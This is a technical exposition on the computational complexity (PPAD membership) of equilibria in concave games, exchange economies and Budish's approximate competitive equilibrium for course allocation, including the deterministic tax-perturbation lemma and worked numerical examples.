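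In Debreu's games, which are more general than Rosen's, each player i has a permitted set Rᵢ(x₋ᵢ) that depends on the others' choices and need not come from one shared set S. Each player then maximises a penalised payoff over this varying set, and the robust theorem applies with L′ > 0 if Rᵢ is Hausdorff Lipschitz. Kapron and Samieefar cover such games with differentiable payoffs by rewriting them as quasi-variational inequalities.

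### Exchange economies

In an exchange economy, n agents trade d goods. Agent i starts with a bundle eᵢ that contains some of every good, sells it at prices p, and buys the best bundle in the budget set

Bᵢ(p) = {x ≥ 0 : p·x ≤ p·eᵢ}.

A *Walrasian equilibrium* consists of prices and a best affordable bundle for each consumer, with the bundles adding up to exactly the total supply. Arrow and Debreu simplified their existence proofs in *Existence of an equilibrium for a competitive economy* (1954) by using what they called an abstract economy, a generalisation of a game.

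Papadimitriou and colleagues use a game with one extra player, who sets the prices. Let z be total demand minus total supply. The price player chooses a price vector p, with entries that sum to 1, to maximise p·z, the value of excess demand. No agent spends more than their income, so p·z ≤ 0. Since p is the price player's best choice, q·z ≤ p·z ≤ 0 for every other price vector q. If q puts all its weight on good k, this gives zₖ ≤ 0, so no good is in short supply. The price player's choice determines what the agents can afford, which makes this a game of Debreu's type.

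To apply the robust theorem, we need to bound how fast budget sets change with prices. If a price is 0, the budget set is unbounded, so the proof keeps every price above a small floor ξ. Even then, the sets can change quickly. An agent who owns one unit of each of two goods has an income of 1 when prices sum to 1. At prices (0.01, 0.99), this income buys 100 units of the first good, but at prices (0.02, 0.98) it buys only 50.

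A *Hoffman bound* turns this into a Lipschitz constant. Under this bound, a point that violates a system of linear inequalities by at most v lies within a constant times v of some point that satisfies them. If a bundle is affordable at p and the prices change by δ, the bundle exceeds the budget by at most a multiple of δ/ξ, because its size is at most of order 1/ξ. Removing goods that cost at least ξ each restores affordability and moves the bundle by at most 1/ξ times that excess. The resulting Lipschitz constant of Bᵢ is d^(3/2)‖eᵢ‖/ξ².

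The floor also increases the utility loss that the penalty can cause. A bundle can have length up to d‖eᵢ‖/ξ, so keeping the loss to at most ε requires γ ≤ εξ²/(d²‖eᵢ‖²). (The printed proof reverses this inequality.) The Kakutani map sends bundles and prices to the near-best bundles at those prices and the near-best prices for those bundles.

At an approximate fixed point, some prices q above the floor may still beat the price player's choice by a small amount c. Putting as much weight on good k as the floor allows gives

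zₖ ≤ 2(c + ξE)

for ξ ≤ 1/(2d), where E is the total quantity of all goods. Excess demand is therefore small if c and ξ are.

Goods could still be left over. Papadimitriou and colleagues rule this out by adding to the map the requirement that agents together demand almost the whole supply of every good. This requirement can leave an image set empty. Suppose the only agent owns one unit of each of two goods and cares only about the total number of units. At prices (0.9, 0.1), the best bundle is ten units of the second good and none of the first. No near-best bundle contains almost a whole unit of the first good, so none meets the requirement.

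We can close the gap after finding the fixed point, as long as more goods never lower an agent's utility. We first reduce everyone's holdings of each over-demanded good in proportion until the total matches supply, which lowers utility only slightly because zₖ is small. The leftover goods are then worth exactly as much as the agents' unspent income. We then give each agent a share of every leftover good in proportion to their unspent income, so that every agent spends all their income and the markets clear exactly.

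The economist John Geanakoplos used only Brouwer's theorem and a similar penalty to prove in 2003 that such equilibria exist. His proof does not by itself establish membership in PPAD, even though finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is in PPAD. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that his map calls an exact optimisation oracle, which is not efficient. The exact best bundle can have irrational coordinates even when all the data are rational. A reduction needs bounds on how far a near-best bundle can be from the best one and on how fast the best one moves with prices. Strong concavity and the robust theorem supply both. With these bounds, a reduction could also colour each grid point using a single computed near-best choice, so set-valued maps are convenient here but not necessary.

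Before this result, membership was known only for piecewise-linear utilities. Some of those markets, and concave games with piecewise-linear structure, have exact rational equilibria, which *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) studies. How hard approximate markets are depends on which condition is relaxed. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) considers markets whose buyers have money instead of goods and whose utilities are sums of piecewise-linear concave functions, one per good. The problem is PPAD-complete for any clearing error below 1/11 if bundles must be exactly optimal, but nobody has proved any hardness if bundles may fall short of optimal by a constant.

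### A recipe for other problems

Papadimitriou and colleagues summarise their method in three steps:

1. Write the equilibrium as a fixed point of a map that sends each point to the maximisers of a concave function over a nonempty, compact, convex set.
2. Prove that this constraint set is Hausdorff Lipschitz.
3. Add a penalty of order ε and apply the robust Berge theorem, which bounds how fast the near-maximisers change. Then apply the computational version of Kakutani's theorem.

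Only the third step carries over unchanged. For concave games, the first step uses the joint maximisation over S, and the second compares S with slightly larger and smaller versions of itself. For markets, the first step needs the price player, and the second needs the price floor and the Hoffman bound. The first step must also include a proof that approximate fixed points are approximate equilibria, because this can fail even when it is routine to prove that exact fixed points are exact equilibria, as with the leftover goods.

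Kapron and Samieefar generalise the robust theorem to *t-resilient* equilibria, in which no member of a group of up to t players can gain even if the whole group deviates together. Because the group chooses jointly, payoffs must be concave in its members' combined choices. Ordinary finite games fail this condition. For example, the payoff x₁x₂ is linear in each player's choice, but when both players choose s it equals s², which is convex. Without the condition, deciding whether a t-resilient equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general. Even with the condition, an equilibrium may not exist. If player 1 picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers 0, while player 2 prefers 1, the pair can always deviate in a way that benefits one of them. Kapron and Samieefar's membership result is for a total version of the problem.

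They also study games in which several leaders move first and several followers respond. A leader's constraints include the followers' equilibrium conditions and are usually not convex, so the first step of the recipe fails and an equilibrium may not exist. They show that a relaxed problem, which replaces these constraints with convex ones, is in PPAD.

Berge's theorem does not apply if payoffs jump. This happens in price competition, where a seller who slightly undercuts a rival can win all the shared customers. *Settling the Time and Structural Complexity of Bertrand Networks* (2026) proves PPAD membership for a network of such sellers by restricting prices to multiples of h = 1/⌈2/ε⌉. This gives a finite game, for which finding an exact equilibrium is already known to be in PPAD. A seller who would prefer a price between two grid points can round it down and lose at most a constant times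 h, so an equilibrium on the grid is also an approximate equilibrium when sellers may charge any price.

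## Course allocation with nearly equal budgets: the existence proof

In an exchange economy, an agent whose favourite bundle becomes slightly too expensive can buy slightly less of it, but a student who can no longer afford a seat in a course loses the whole seat. Demand for courses therefore jumps as prices change, and the previous section's penalties and relaxations do not smooth these jumps.

A *course allocation problem* has M courses and N students. Course j has qⱼ seats. Each student has a list of permissible bundles of at most k courses. The list excludes bundles with timetable clashes or courses the student isn't qualified to take. The student ranks these bundles without ties. The ranking can be arbitrary, so a student may want two courses only together, or either one but not both. The task is to give every student a bundle without charging real money.

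*Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, which Duncan Foley (1967) and Hal Varian (1974) developed for divisible goods, gives all students the same budget of artificial money. Each student receives the best permissible bundle they can afford, at prices that balance demand and supply. No student envies another, because each could have afforded any other student's bundle.

Artificial money is worthless after the allocation, so students should spend it whenever that gets them a better bundle. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008), a draft that contains the full existence proof, gives an example in which Alice has 1,000 points and values four courses at 700, 200, 50 and 50. The prices are 900, 250, 100 and 75. She should get the first course and either the third or the fourth. A mechanism that treated points as real money would give her nothing, because every course costs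 more than she values it.

### Why equal budgets can fail

Suppose two students want the only seat in a course and each has a budget of 1. Both demand the seat at any price up to 1, and neither can afford it at a higher price, which leaves it empty, so no price clears the market. If the budgets are instead 1 and 1.05, a price of 1.02 clears the market because only the student with the larger budget can afford the seat.

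With equal budgets, the number of students assigned to a course can differ from its capacity by as much as the capacity itself. If 200 students each have a budget of 1 and want a course with 100 seats, a price up to 1 leaves the course 100 students over capacity, and a higher price leaves it empty. If all the budgets differ slightly, a price between the 100th and 101st highest budgets fills the course exactly.

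Very unequal budgets always allow exact clearing. Budish gives the students budgets of 1, 1 + k, (1 + k)², and so on. When a course fills, its price is 1/k of the budget of the student who takes the last seat, and courses that never fill are free. Each student can afford any k courses that still have seats after richer students have chosen, but no course that richer students have filled. This is a serial dictatorship, in which students choose whole bundles one after another, and the last student may find only unpopular courses left.

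If budgets are nearly equal, any envy between students disappears when we remove a single course from the envied bundle. Suppose instead that student i prefers student j's bundle to their own, no matter which one course we remove from it. If j has m courses, then i can't afford any of the m reduced bundles. The prices of these bundles add up to m − 1 times the price of j's full bundle, so j's budget must be more than m/(m − 1) times i's. With at most five courses per student, this is impossible if budgets differ by less than 25%.

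### Budish's theorem

An *(α, β)-CEEI* consists of a price pⱼ ≥ 0 for each course, a budget for each student and a bundle for each student, such that

1. each student's bundle is the best permissible bundle that the student can afford,
2. every budget lies between 1 and 1 + β, and
3. the clearing error √(z₁² + … + z_M²) is at most α.

Here zⱼ is the number of students in course j minus qⱼ if the course has a positive price. If the course is free, zⱼ is the larger of this difference and 0. Empty seats in a free course do not count, since no lower price could attract more students. An exact equilibrium from equal incomes has α = β = 0. The approximate version is called A-CEEI.

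**Budish's theorem.** For every β > 0, every course allocation problem has an (α, β)-CEEI with α = √(kM/2).

Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, describes the budgets as "unequal but arbitrarily close together". The organiser can choose target budgets in advance, for instance by lottery or seniority, and the final budgets will be as close to the targets as desired.

The bound does not depend on the number of students or seats. For k = 5 and M = 50, which Budish takes from one semester at Harvard Business School, the bound is √125 ≈ 11.2, compared with about 4,500 allocated seats. This allows an error of 11 seats in one course or 3 seats in each of 13 courses. Because the bound limits the Euclidean length of the error, the total can be larger when the errors are spread out. Errors of one seat in each of 25 courses and two seats in each of the other 25 have length exactly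 √125 but add up to 75 seats.

### The steps of the proof

| Step | Result | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tax each student's bundles slightly | few students reach the limit of their budgets at the same prices | random |
| 2. Define a price adjustment map f | exact equilibria correspond to fixed points of f | constructive |
| 3. Fill in the jumps of f | a set-valued map F that satisfies Kakutani's hypotheses | constructive |
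| 4. Apply Kakutani's theorem | prices p\* that belong to F(p\*) | fixed-point |
| 5. Average the demands near p\* | probabilities for bundles that clear the market on average | constructive |
| 6. Draw one bundle per student | whole bundles with a small clearing error | random |
| 7. Adjust the budgets | budgets at which these bundles are the students' best choices | constructive |

For student i and bundle x, the *budget hyperplane* is the set of prices at which i can exactly afford x. Demand changes only when prices cross such a hyperplane. If two students have the same budget and want the same bundle, their hyperplanes coincide and both students switch at once.

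Giving every student a different budget is not enough. Suppose five students have budgets of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04 and want the bundles AB, AC, BD, CD and AD respectively. If courses A to D are priced at 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.53, each bundle costs exactly the budget of the student who wants it. The five students' budget hyperplanes therefore meet at one point in the four-dimensional price space.

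The proof therefore gives each student i a separate tax τ(i, x) for each bundle x, so that i can buy x if its price is at most bᵢ + τ(i, x). A positive τ is a subsidy. The taxes are tiny, they are larger for bundles the student likes more, and they keep every adjusted budget between 1 and 1 + β. If we choose them at random subject to these conditions, with probability 1 at most M hyperplanes meet at any point.

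Othman and colleagues point out that later steps of the proof need a stronger condition, *general position*, which requires hyperplanes that meet at a common point to be linearly independent. Without the fifth student, only four hyperplanes meet in the example, which is within the limit of M = 4. But AB and CD together always cost the same as AC and BD together, so no nearby prices can make AB and CD both affordable and AC and BD both too expensive.

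**The price map.** Let z(p) be the vector of excess demand at prices p, meaning the number of students who want each course minus its seats. The map f raises the price of each over-filled course and lowers the price of each under-filled one:

f(p) = p + z(p)/(2N).

If the new price of a free course is negative, the proof keeps the negative price but charges students 0. A fixed point of f is then an exact equilibrium. But with one seat and two students who each have a budget of 1, f has no fixed point, because it adds 1/4 to any price from 0 to 1 and subtracts 1/4 from any higher price.

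To fill in the jumps in f, let F(p) be the smallest closed convex set containing every limit of f(p′) as p′ approaches p. Where f is continuous, F(p) is the single point f(p). In the one-seat example, f jumps at p = 1, and F(1) is the interval from 0.75 to 1.25. A 1991 lemma by Ludwig Cromme and Immo Diener shows that this construction always gives an upper semicontinuous map.

Kakutani's theorem gives prices p\* with p\* ∈ F(p\*). In the one-seat example, p\* = 1. At that price, the average of demand for two seats and demand for none, with equal weights, is one seat.

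Near p\*, only students with a budget hyperplane through p\* can change their demand. A student with w such hyperplanes chooses among at most w + 1 bundles, depending on which of the w bundles are affordable. Since p\* belongs to F(p\*), some average of the demands near p\* clears the market. This average gives each of these students a probability for each of their nearby bundles. If they draw their bundles with these probabilities, expected excess demand is 0 for every course with a positive price and at most 0 for every free course.

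Budish illustrates this with four courses of two seats each and four students:

| Student | Budget | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,203 | A, B and C | D |
| 2 | 1,202 | A, B and D | C |
| 3 | 1,201 | A, C and D | B |
| 4 | 1,200 | B, C and D | A |

At prices 402, 401, 400 and 399, every student's first choice costs exactly their budget, and a slight price rise makes them switch to their second. If each student gets each choice with probability 1/2, every student takes half a seat in every course on average, so expected demand is two seats per course.

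**Rounding.** Each student with a hyperplane through p\* independently draws one whole bundle with these probabilities. The deviations from the average are independent and have mean 0, so the expected squared length of the total error is the sum of the students' variances.

Let σ be the largest squared distance between two bundles. Two disjoint bundles of k courses differ in 2k entries, so σ ≤ 2k. A student who draws the first of two bundles with probability a has variance at most a(1 − a)σ ≤ σ/4. In general, a student with w hyperplanes and probabilities a₀, …, a_w has variance at most

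(σ/2)(1 − Σa_f²) ≤ (σ/2) · w/(w + 1) ≤ wσ/4.

At most M hyperplanes pass through p\*, so the variances add up to at most σM/4 ≤ kM/2. At least one outcome of the draw has a squared clearing error no greater than the average, so its clearing error is at most √(kM/2). For free courses, average demand may leave seats empty, but this can only reduce the clearing error.

In the four-student example, each student's two choices differ in all four courses. Each variance is 1, so the bound is 2. All 16 outcomes have an error of exactly 2. For example, if student 1 gets their first choice and the others get their second, courses A, B and C are full and D has two empty seats.

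Budish uses examples of this kind to argue that the bound is tight. In this one, rounding near these prices cannot give a smaller error, but other prices can. If D costs 1,201.5 and the other courses are free, students 1 and 2 get their first choice and students 3 and 4 get their second. A and B are then each one student over capacity and D has one empty seat, so the error is √3 ≈ 1.73.

The rounding argument is also useful outside course allocation. The Shapley–Folkman theorem bounds how far a sum of many sets can be from being convex. Budish and Reny (2020) show in *An improved bound for the Shapley–Folkman theorem* that Budish's argument improves the usual bound by up to 30%. For 100 courses and five courses per student, the bound on the clearing error falls from about 22 to 15.8.

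If the draw gives student i the bundle x, the proof keeps the prices p\*, sets i's final budget to bᵢ + τ(i, x) and removes all the taxes. The student can still afford x. Any bundle the student likes more has a larger τ, so if the student could only just afford it before, they can no longer afford it. For example, a student with bᵢ = 1 might have τ = 0.003 for a favourite bundle costing 1.003 and τ = 0.001 for the bundle drawn. The final budget is then 1.001, which is too little for the favourite.

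### Three obstacles to a PPAD proof

A reduction to End-of-Line must be deterministic and run in polynomial time. The constructive steps meet both requirements if the input lists each student's permissible bundles in order. The general position, fixed point and rounding steps each need a new argument.

Random taxes put the hyperplanes in general position with probability 1, but a reduction has to write down specific taxes with polynomially many digits. Checking every set of hyperplanes that might meet would take too long. If 500 students list 100 bundles each, there are 50,000 hyperplanes, and with 50 courses there are more than 10¹⁷³ sets of 51 to check.

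*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025) avoids the taxes by drawing each student's budget from a continuous distribution. If both budgets in the one-seat example are uniform between 1 and 1.05, each student can afford the seat at a price of 1.025 with probability 1/2, so expected demand is one seat. Expected demand changes continuously with prices, so Brouwer's theorem is enough.

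This gives each student a lottery over bundles, and Nguyen and colleagues correlate the budget draws so that each student receives a whole bundle. No course ends up more than k − 1 students over capacity, however many courses there are. For k = 5, the limit is four students per course. Budish's bound with M = 50 allows one course to be 11 students over capacity, but it rules out all 50 courses being four over, which is a clearing error of about 28, so neither bound implies the other. Nguyen and colleagues also derive an A-CEEI with Budish's bound from their equilibrium, but leave the complexity of computing that equilibrium to future work.

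The hyperplanes cut price space into finitely many regions, so one could in principle find p\* by checking them all, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of courses. A reduction to End-of-Line avoids checking every region, but it has to handle the jumps of F. Interpolating between grid points only gives a point near the graph of F, and the averaging step needs prices exactly on the relevant hyperplanes.

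The rounding argument proves that some outcome has a small error but does not identify one. With 50 hyperplanes through p\*, each belonging to a different student, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible outcomes. A reduction must deterministically choose one with a small error without trying them all.

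## Perturbing the budgets without randomness

Consider four courses with one seat each and four students with budgets of 1. The students want the bundles {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3} and {2,4} respectively, and nothing else. If every course costs 1/2, each bundle costs exactly 1, so all four budget hyperplanes pass through this price vector. If each student gets their bundle with probability 1/2, expected demand is one seat in every course. The market also clears exactly if the first two students get their bundles and the other two get nothing.

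No prices near 1/2 produce that outcome because, as with AB, CD, AC and BD in the previous section, the two pairs of bundles always have the same total cost. The opposite outcome, in which only the last two students get their bundles, is impossible for the same reason. Of the 16 combinations of affordable and unaffordable bundles, these two are the only ones that would clear the market. The other 14 all occur near 1/2, and each has a clearing error of at least √2.

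### What general position provides

A bundle's vector has a 1 for every course in the bundle and a 0 for every other course. The hyperplanes are in general position if those sharing a point have linearly independent bundle vectors. In the example, the vectors are dependent because those of {1,2} and {3,4} have the same sum as those of {1,3} and {2,4}.

At most M vectors in M-dimensional space can be linearly independent, so in general position at most M hyperplanes pass through any point. The rounding step needs this limit because it adds one variance term per hyperplane. If 200 students with budgets of 1 want the same course with 100 seats, 200 hyperplanes coincide at a price of 1. Each student has variance 1/4, so the error bound is √50, or about 7 seats, and it grows with the number of students. With a single hyperplane at the market-clearing price, the bound is 1/2, so the error must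 be 0 because seats are whole numbers.

General position also ensures that every combination of affordable and unaffordable bundles occurs near the fixed point p\*. To make some bundles cheaper and the others more expensive, we need a direction v with x·v = −1 for each bundle x that should become cheaper and x·v = 1 for each of the others. If the bundle vectors are linearly independent, such a v exists for any choice of signs.

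Budish requires only that at most M hyperplanes meet at any point and that students' adjusted budgets differ. He then states in his proof that every combination of demands occurs near p\*, but this does not follow. Suppose the four students get taxes of 0.001, 0.004, 0.002 and 0.003. Their adjusted budgets all differ, but at prices of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.502 every bundle again costs exactly what its student can spend, and the same two combinations are missing.

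The gap does not affect his theorem. His last step keeps the prices p\* and makes a bundle unaffordable by slightly lowering its tax. This can be done for each student separately. Changing the prices might not work, even with independent vectors. At prices of 0 and 1, for example, the bundles {1,2} and {2} both cost 1, and making only {2} unaffordable would require a negative price for course 1. Othman and colleagues state their rounding result in terms of prices near p\* that produce the chosen demands, so they need the stronger condition.

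### The tax lemma

Othman and colleagues take as input any β, ε > 0 and a starting budget bᵢ between 1 and 1 + β for each student. They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find taxes τ(i, x) that satisfy five conditions:

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| 1. −ε < τ(i, x) < ε | Final budgets are within ε of the starting budgets. |
| 2. τ(i, x) > τ(i, x′) if student i prefers x to x′ | Each student's assigned bundle is the best one they can afford with their final budget. |
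| 3. Every bᵢ + τ(i, x) is between 1 and 1 + β | Final budgets respect the limit on inequality. |
| 4. No two of the sums bᵢ + τ(i, x) are equal | No two hyperplanes coincide. |
| 5. No hyperplanes with linearly dependent bundle vectors share a point | At most M hyperplanes pass through p\*, and every combination of demands occurs nearby. |

Condition 5 makes condition 4 unnecessary because it already prevents two hyperplanes from coinciding. Hyperplanes can coincide only if they belong to the same bundle, and condition 5 rules this out because two copies of one vector are linearly dependent. Budish needs condition 4 because his limit of M hyperplanes per point allows two of them to coincide.

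The lemma removes randomness from the taxes, but a school may still want to draw the budgets at random. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) cites Budish's result that when budget differences are random, any remaining envy comes only from how the mechanism breaks ties. This implies that when there are many students, they can gain very little by misreporting their preferences. A school can draw the starting budgets by lottery and then run the deterministic algorithm on them.

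### Taxes that shrink very fast

Let β̄ = min{β, ε}/2. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a student and a permissible bundle, one at a time, and gives the ν-th pair a tax of

τ(i, x) = ±β̄·M^(−2νM).

The first step is to round every starting budget to a multiple of β̄·M^(−M). The number of courses, M, must be at least two, because M = 1 would give every tax the same size.

For the four students in the example, M = 4, so each tax is 4⁸ = 65,536 times smaller than the one before. If β = ε = 0.02, then β̄ = 0.01, and positive taxes in the order {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3}, {2,4} are about

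1.5 × 10⁻⁷, 2.3 × 10⁻¹², 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 5.4 × 10⁻²².

The hyperplanes could meet only if the first two taxes had the same sum as the last two, but the first tax alone is billions of times larger than the last two together. With these taxes, the market also has prices that clear it exactly. Let a be the first tax, and set the prices of courses 1 and 2 to 1/2 + a/2 and those of courses 3 and 4 to 1/2. The first student can then just afford {1,2}, which costs 1 + a, and the second can afford {3,4}, which costs 1. The other two bundles each cost 1 + a/2, which their students cannot afford.

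### Signs and order

Condition 3 determines the sign of the taxes for some students. A student with a starting budget of 1 needs positive taxes, because a negative tax would lower the adjusted budget below 1. A student with a starting budget of 1 + β needs negative taxes. A simple rule is to use only positive taxes for budgets up to 1 + β/2 and only negative taxes for higher budgets. To preserve condition 3, we round budgets up if the taxes are positive and down if they are negative. The rounding counts as part of the tax, but it shifts all of a student's taxes equally, so it doesn't affect their order.

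Condition 2 determines the order in which the algorithm must process each student's bundles. The sizes of the taxes shrink as the algorithm proceeds, so positive taxes fall and negative taxes rise towards 0. The algorithm must therefore start with the most-preferred bundle for a student with positive taxes, and with the least-preferred bundle for a student with negative taxes. The pairs of different students can be interleaved in any way.

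In a footnote, Othman and colleagues process each student's bundles in reverse order of preference to guarantee condition 2. If this means starting with the least preferred bundle, the order is correct only for negative taxes. When all starting budgets are 1, every tax is positive, and this order violates condition 2 for every student who lists at least two bundles.

This would matter in the last step of the existence proof. Suppose a student with a budget of 1 prefers A to B and has taxes of 0.001 for A and 0.003 for B. If A costs 1.001 and B costs 1.003 at p\*, the student can just afford either. If the draw assigns B, the final budget is 1.003. The student could then afford A, so B is not their best affordable bundle. The one-sign rule and the corresponding order prevent this. They do not affect the proof of condition 5, which uses only the sizes of the taxes.

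### Why no dependent hyperplanes meet

Suppose some hyperplanes with linearly dependent bundle vectors share a point p. Choose a smallest dependent set among them. Let x₁, …, x_m be its bundle vectors, with x_m belonging to the pair that the algorithm processed last, and let ν be that pair's number. Let c₁, …, c_m be the adjusted budgets, each a starting budget plus a tax.

1. **Express the last bundle in terms of the others.** Because no smaller set is dependent, x₁, …, x_{m−1} are independent and x_m = α₁x₁ + … + α_{m−1}x_{m−1} for exactly one choice of coefficients.

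2. **Apply Cramer's rule.** We can choose m − 1 courses such that x₁, …, x_{m−1} remain independent when we look only at those courses. Their entries form a square matrix X of zeros and ones, with determinant D ≠ 0. By Cramer's rule, αₗ = Dₗ/D, where Dₗ is the determinant after we replace column l of X with the corresponding entries of x_m. All these determinants are integers. Each is a sum of at most (m − 1)! terms equal to 1 or −1, and m − 1 ≤ M, so their absolute values are at most M!, which is less than M^M.

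3. **Compare the costs.** Since p lies on all the hyperplanes, xₗ·p = cₗ for every l. Taking the cost of both sides of the equation in step 1 and multiplying by D gives

   D·c_m = D₁c₁ + … + D_{m−1}c_{m−1}.

4. **Look for a remainder.** Let u = β̄·M^(−2(ν−1)M), the size of the tax just before the last one. All starting budgets and all earlier taxes are integer multiples of u, so the right-hand side is too. On the left, c_m is a starting budget plus the last tax, τ. Hence D·τ must also be an integer multiple of u. But the absolute value of D·τ is |D|·M^(−2M)·u, which is more than 0 and less than M^(−M)·u. No integer multiple of u lies in that range, so the hyperplanes cannot meet.

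The printed proof multiplies the coefficients by M^M instead of D, but this does not always make them integers. With three courses, for example, the vector of {1,2,3} is half the sum of the vectors of {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, so each coefficient is 1/2. Multiplying by M^M = 27 gives 27/2, which is not an integer. D is 2 or −2 here, so multiplying by D gives integers.

Condition 1 holds because the taxes and the rounding together are smaller than ε. For condition 4, two rounded starting budgets are either equal or differ by at least β̄·M^(−M), which is more than any two taxes can add up to. If they are equal, the adjusted budgets still differ because no two taxes have the same size.

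The remainder argument also shows by how much dependent hyperplanes miss each other. At any prices, the two sides of the equation in step 3 differ by at least |τ|. The equation has at most M + 1 terms with coefficients below M^M, so at least one bundle's price differs from its adjusted budget by at least

|τ| / ((M + 1)·M^M).

This is useful because a fixed-point search may return only approximate prices. If the costs of several bundles all differ from their adjusted budgets by less than this amount, with the smallest tax in place of τ, the bundles' vectors must be linearly independent, so their hyperplanes meet at some point.

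### How many digits the taxes need

If there are n pairs in total, the last tax needs about 2nM·log₂M binary digits, plus those of β̄. This is polynomial in n and M. For 500 students with 100 bundles each and 50 courses, n = 50,000 and the last tax has about 28 million digits. Storing all the taxes in full would take nearly 90 gigabytes. The algorithm uses these long numbers to avoid checking the more than 10¹⁷³ sets of hyperplanes that might meet.

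The bound M^M on the determinants is loose when bundles are small. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its columns, so bundles of at most k courses give determinants of at most k^(M/2). For k = 5 and M = 50, this is less than 2⁵⁹. Making each tax 2⁵⁹ times smaller than the one before, rather than 50¹⁰⁰ times, would therefore be enough, and would shorten the last tax to about 3 million digits.

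Random taxes can have far fewer digits. For any smallest dependent set, once all taxes but one are fixed, at most one value of the remaining tax makes the hyperplanes meet. If each tax has 600 random binary digits, the hyperplanes in a given set meet with probability at most 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, and the probability that this happens for any set in this example is less than one in a million. A few more digits are enough to keep each student's taxes in the right order. Most random choices would therefore work, but the reduction has to produce one that certainly does.

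### Preferences as explicit lists

The number of digits is polynomial in the length of the input only if n is too. Othman and colleagues therefore assume that the input lists, in order of preference, every bundle that a student prefers to getting nothing. The number of pairs then cannot exceed the length of the input.

The assumption excludes shorter ways of describing preferences, such as giving each course a value and preferring bundles with a higher total. In Budish's analysis of data from Harvard Business School, each student ranks about 15 courses per semester, and he assumes that students compare bundles by the average rank of their courses. Those 15 ranks describe preferences over 3,003 bundles of five courses.

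If the maximum bundle size k is fixed, we can still expand a short description into a list of polynomial length. The list may still be long, since 50 courses give 2,369,935 bundles of one to five courses. If k can grow with the number of courses, the list can be exponentially long. A student who would accept any combination of 50 courses has about 10¹⁵ permissible bundles, and the smallest tax would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ digits.

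Even with shorter taxes, the reduction would need lists, because it also has to compute each student's demand at given prices. With a list, it can go through the bundles from the top until it finds one the student can afford. If the input gives only a value for each course, finding the affordable bundle with the highest total value is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when bundles can be large. Unless P = NP, the price map would then not be computable in polynomial time, and the usual reduction to End-of-Line would fail.

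## Finding the prices and assigning whole bundles without randomness

Once taxes put the budget hyperplanes in general position, the reduction still has to find the prices p\* and give every student a whole bundle. A small market with two courses, each with one seat, illustrates both steps. Student A wants both courses or nothing and can spend 1.03 on the pair. Student B wants one course, prefers course 1 to course 2, and can spend 1.01 on course 1. These limits are adjusted budgets, which include the taxes. At prices of 1.01 for course 1 and 0.02 for course 2, A can exactly afford both courses and B can exactly afford course 1.

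### The price map and its boundary

In the existence proof, the price map f adds z(p)/(2N) to the prices p, where z(p) is excess demand and N is the number of students. Since the price of a free course may become negative, a function t replaces negative entries of a price vector p̃ by 0 and entries above a cap of 1 + β + ε by the cap. Students pay t(p̃), and

f(p̃) = t(p̃) + z(t(p̃))/(2N).

We can assume that no course has more than N seats. Excess demand is then between −N and N, so f changes each price by at most 1/2. If we let each entry of p̃ range from 1/2 below 0 to 1/2 above the cap, f maps this larger cube into itself.

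Suppose there are 100 students and a free course has 30 empty seats. The map sends its price to −30/200 = −0.15. Students still pay 0 at that price, so demand doesn't change and −0.15 is a fixed point. A negative price thus records the number of empty seats. No student can afford a course priced at the cap, so f always lowers its price.

As before, F(p̃) is the convex set that fills in the jump of f at p̃. In the two-course market, demand near (1.01, 0.02) depends only on which of the two students can afford their favourite bundle:

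| Prices near (1.01, 0.02) | A takes | B takes | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ 1.01 and p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.03 | 1 and 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| p₁ ≤ 1.01 and p₁ + p₂ > 1.03 | nothing | 1 | (0, −1) |
| p₁ > 1.01 and p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.03 | 1 and 2 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| p₁ > 1.01 and p₁ + p₂ > 1.03 | nothing | 2 | (−1, 0) |

Since 2N = 4, f moves one price by 0.25 in each case. F(1.01, 0.02) is therefore the square whose corners lie 0.25 to the right, to the left, above and below (1.01, 0.02). That point is the centre of the square, so it lies in F(1.01, 0.02) and is a Kakutani fixed point.

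### Computing one point of F(p)

The general argument that places Kakutani problems in PPAD selects image points and interpolates between them. It needs only one point of F(p) for each grid point p, which Othman and colleagues find by moving off the hyperplanes that pass through p.

Let g be the size of the smallest tax, and use it as the grid spacing. Every adjusted budget is an integer multiple of g, and so is the price of every bundle at a grid point. A bundle's price therefore either equals the student's adjusted budget or differs from it by at least g. (The printed spacing contains a factor of √M, which makes the grid prices irrational unless the number of courses M is a perfect square.)

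We now raise every price between 0 and the cap by g/(2k), where k is the largest number of courses in a bundle. A bundle that a student can exactly afford costs at least 1, so it contains a course with a positive price, and the rise makes it too expensive. The price of any other bundle changes by at most g/2, too little to move the prices across its hyperplane. So demand at the new prices is unambiguous, and it stays the same as the step shrinks towards 0. Adding the resulting excess demand, divided by 2N, to the original prices gives a point of F(p).

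With g = 0.01 and k = 2 in the two-course market, the step moves the prices from (1.01, 0.02) to (1.0125, 0.0225). Both courses together cost 1.035, so A buys nothing. Course 1 costs 1.0125, so B takes course 2. Excess demand is (−1, 0), and the computed point of F is (0.76, 0.02), the left corner of the square.

A circuit can get the same result without taking the step. It picks the first bundle on each student's list that costs strictly less than its adjusted budget. This rule gives a point of F at any rational prices, so the grid can be as fine as the rest of the proof requires.

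### From the grid to exact prices

Othman and colleagues cite Papadimitriou's 1994 theorem to conclude that finding a fixed point of F is in PPAD. Their next lemma starts from an exact fixed point p\*, with some students exactly at their limits. In the 2018 version of the proof, they don't explain how to get from the output of a PPAD problem to such a point.

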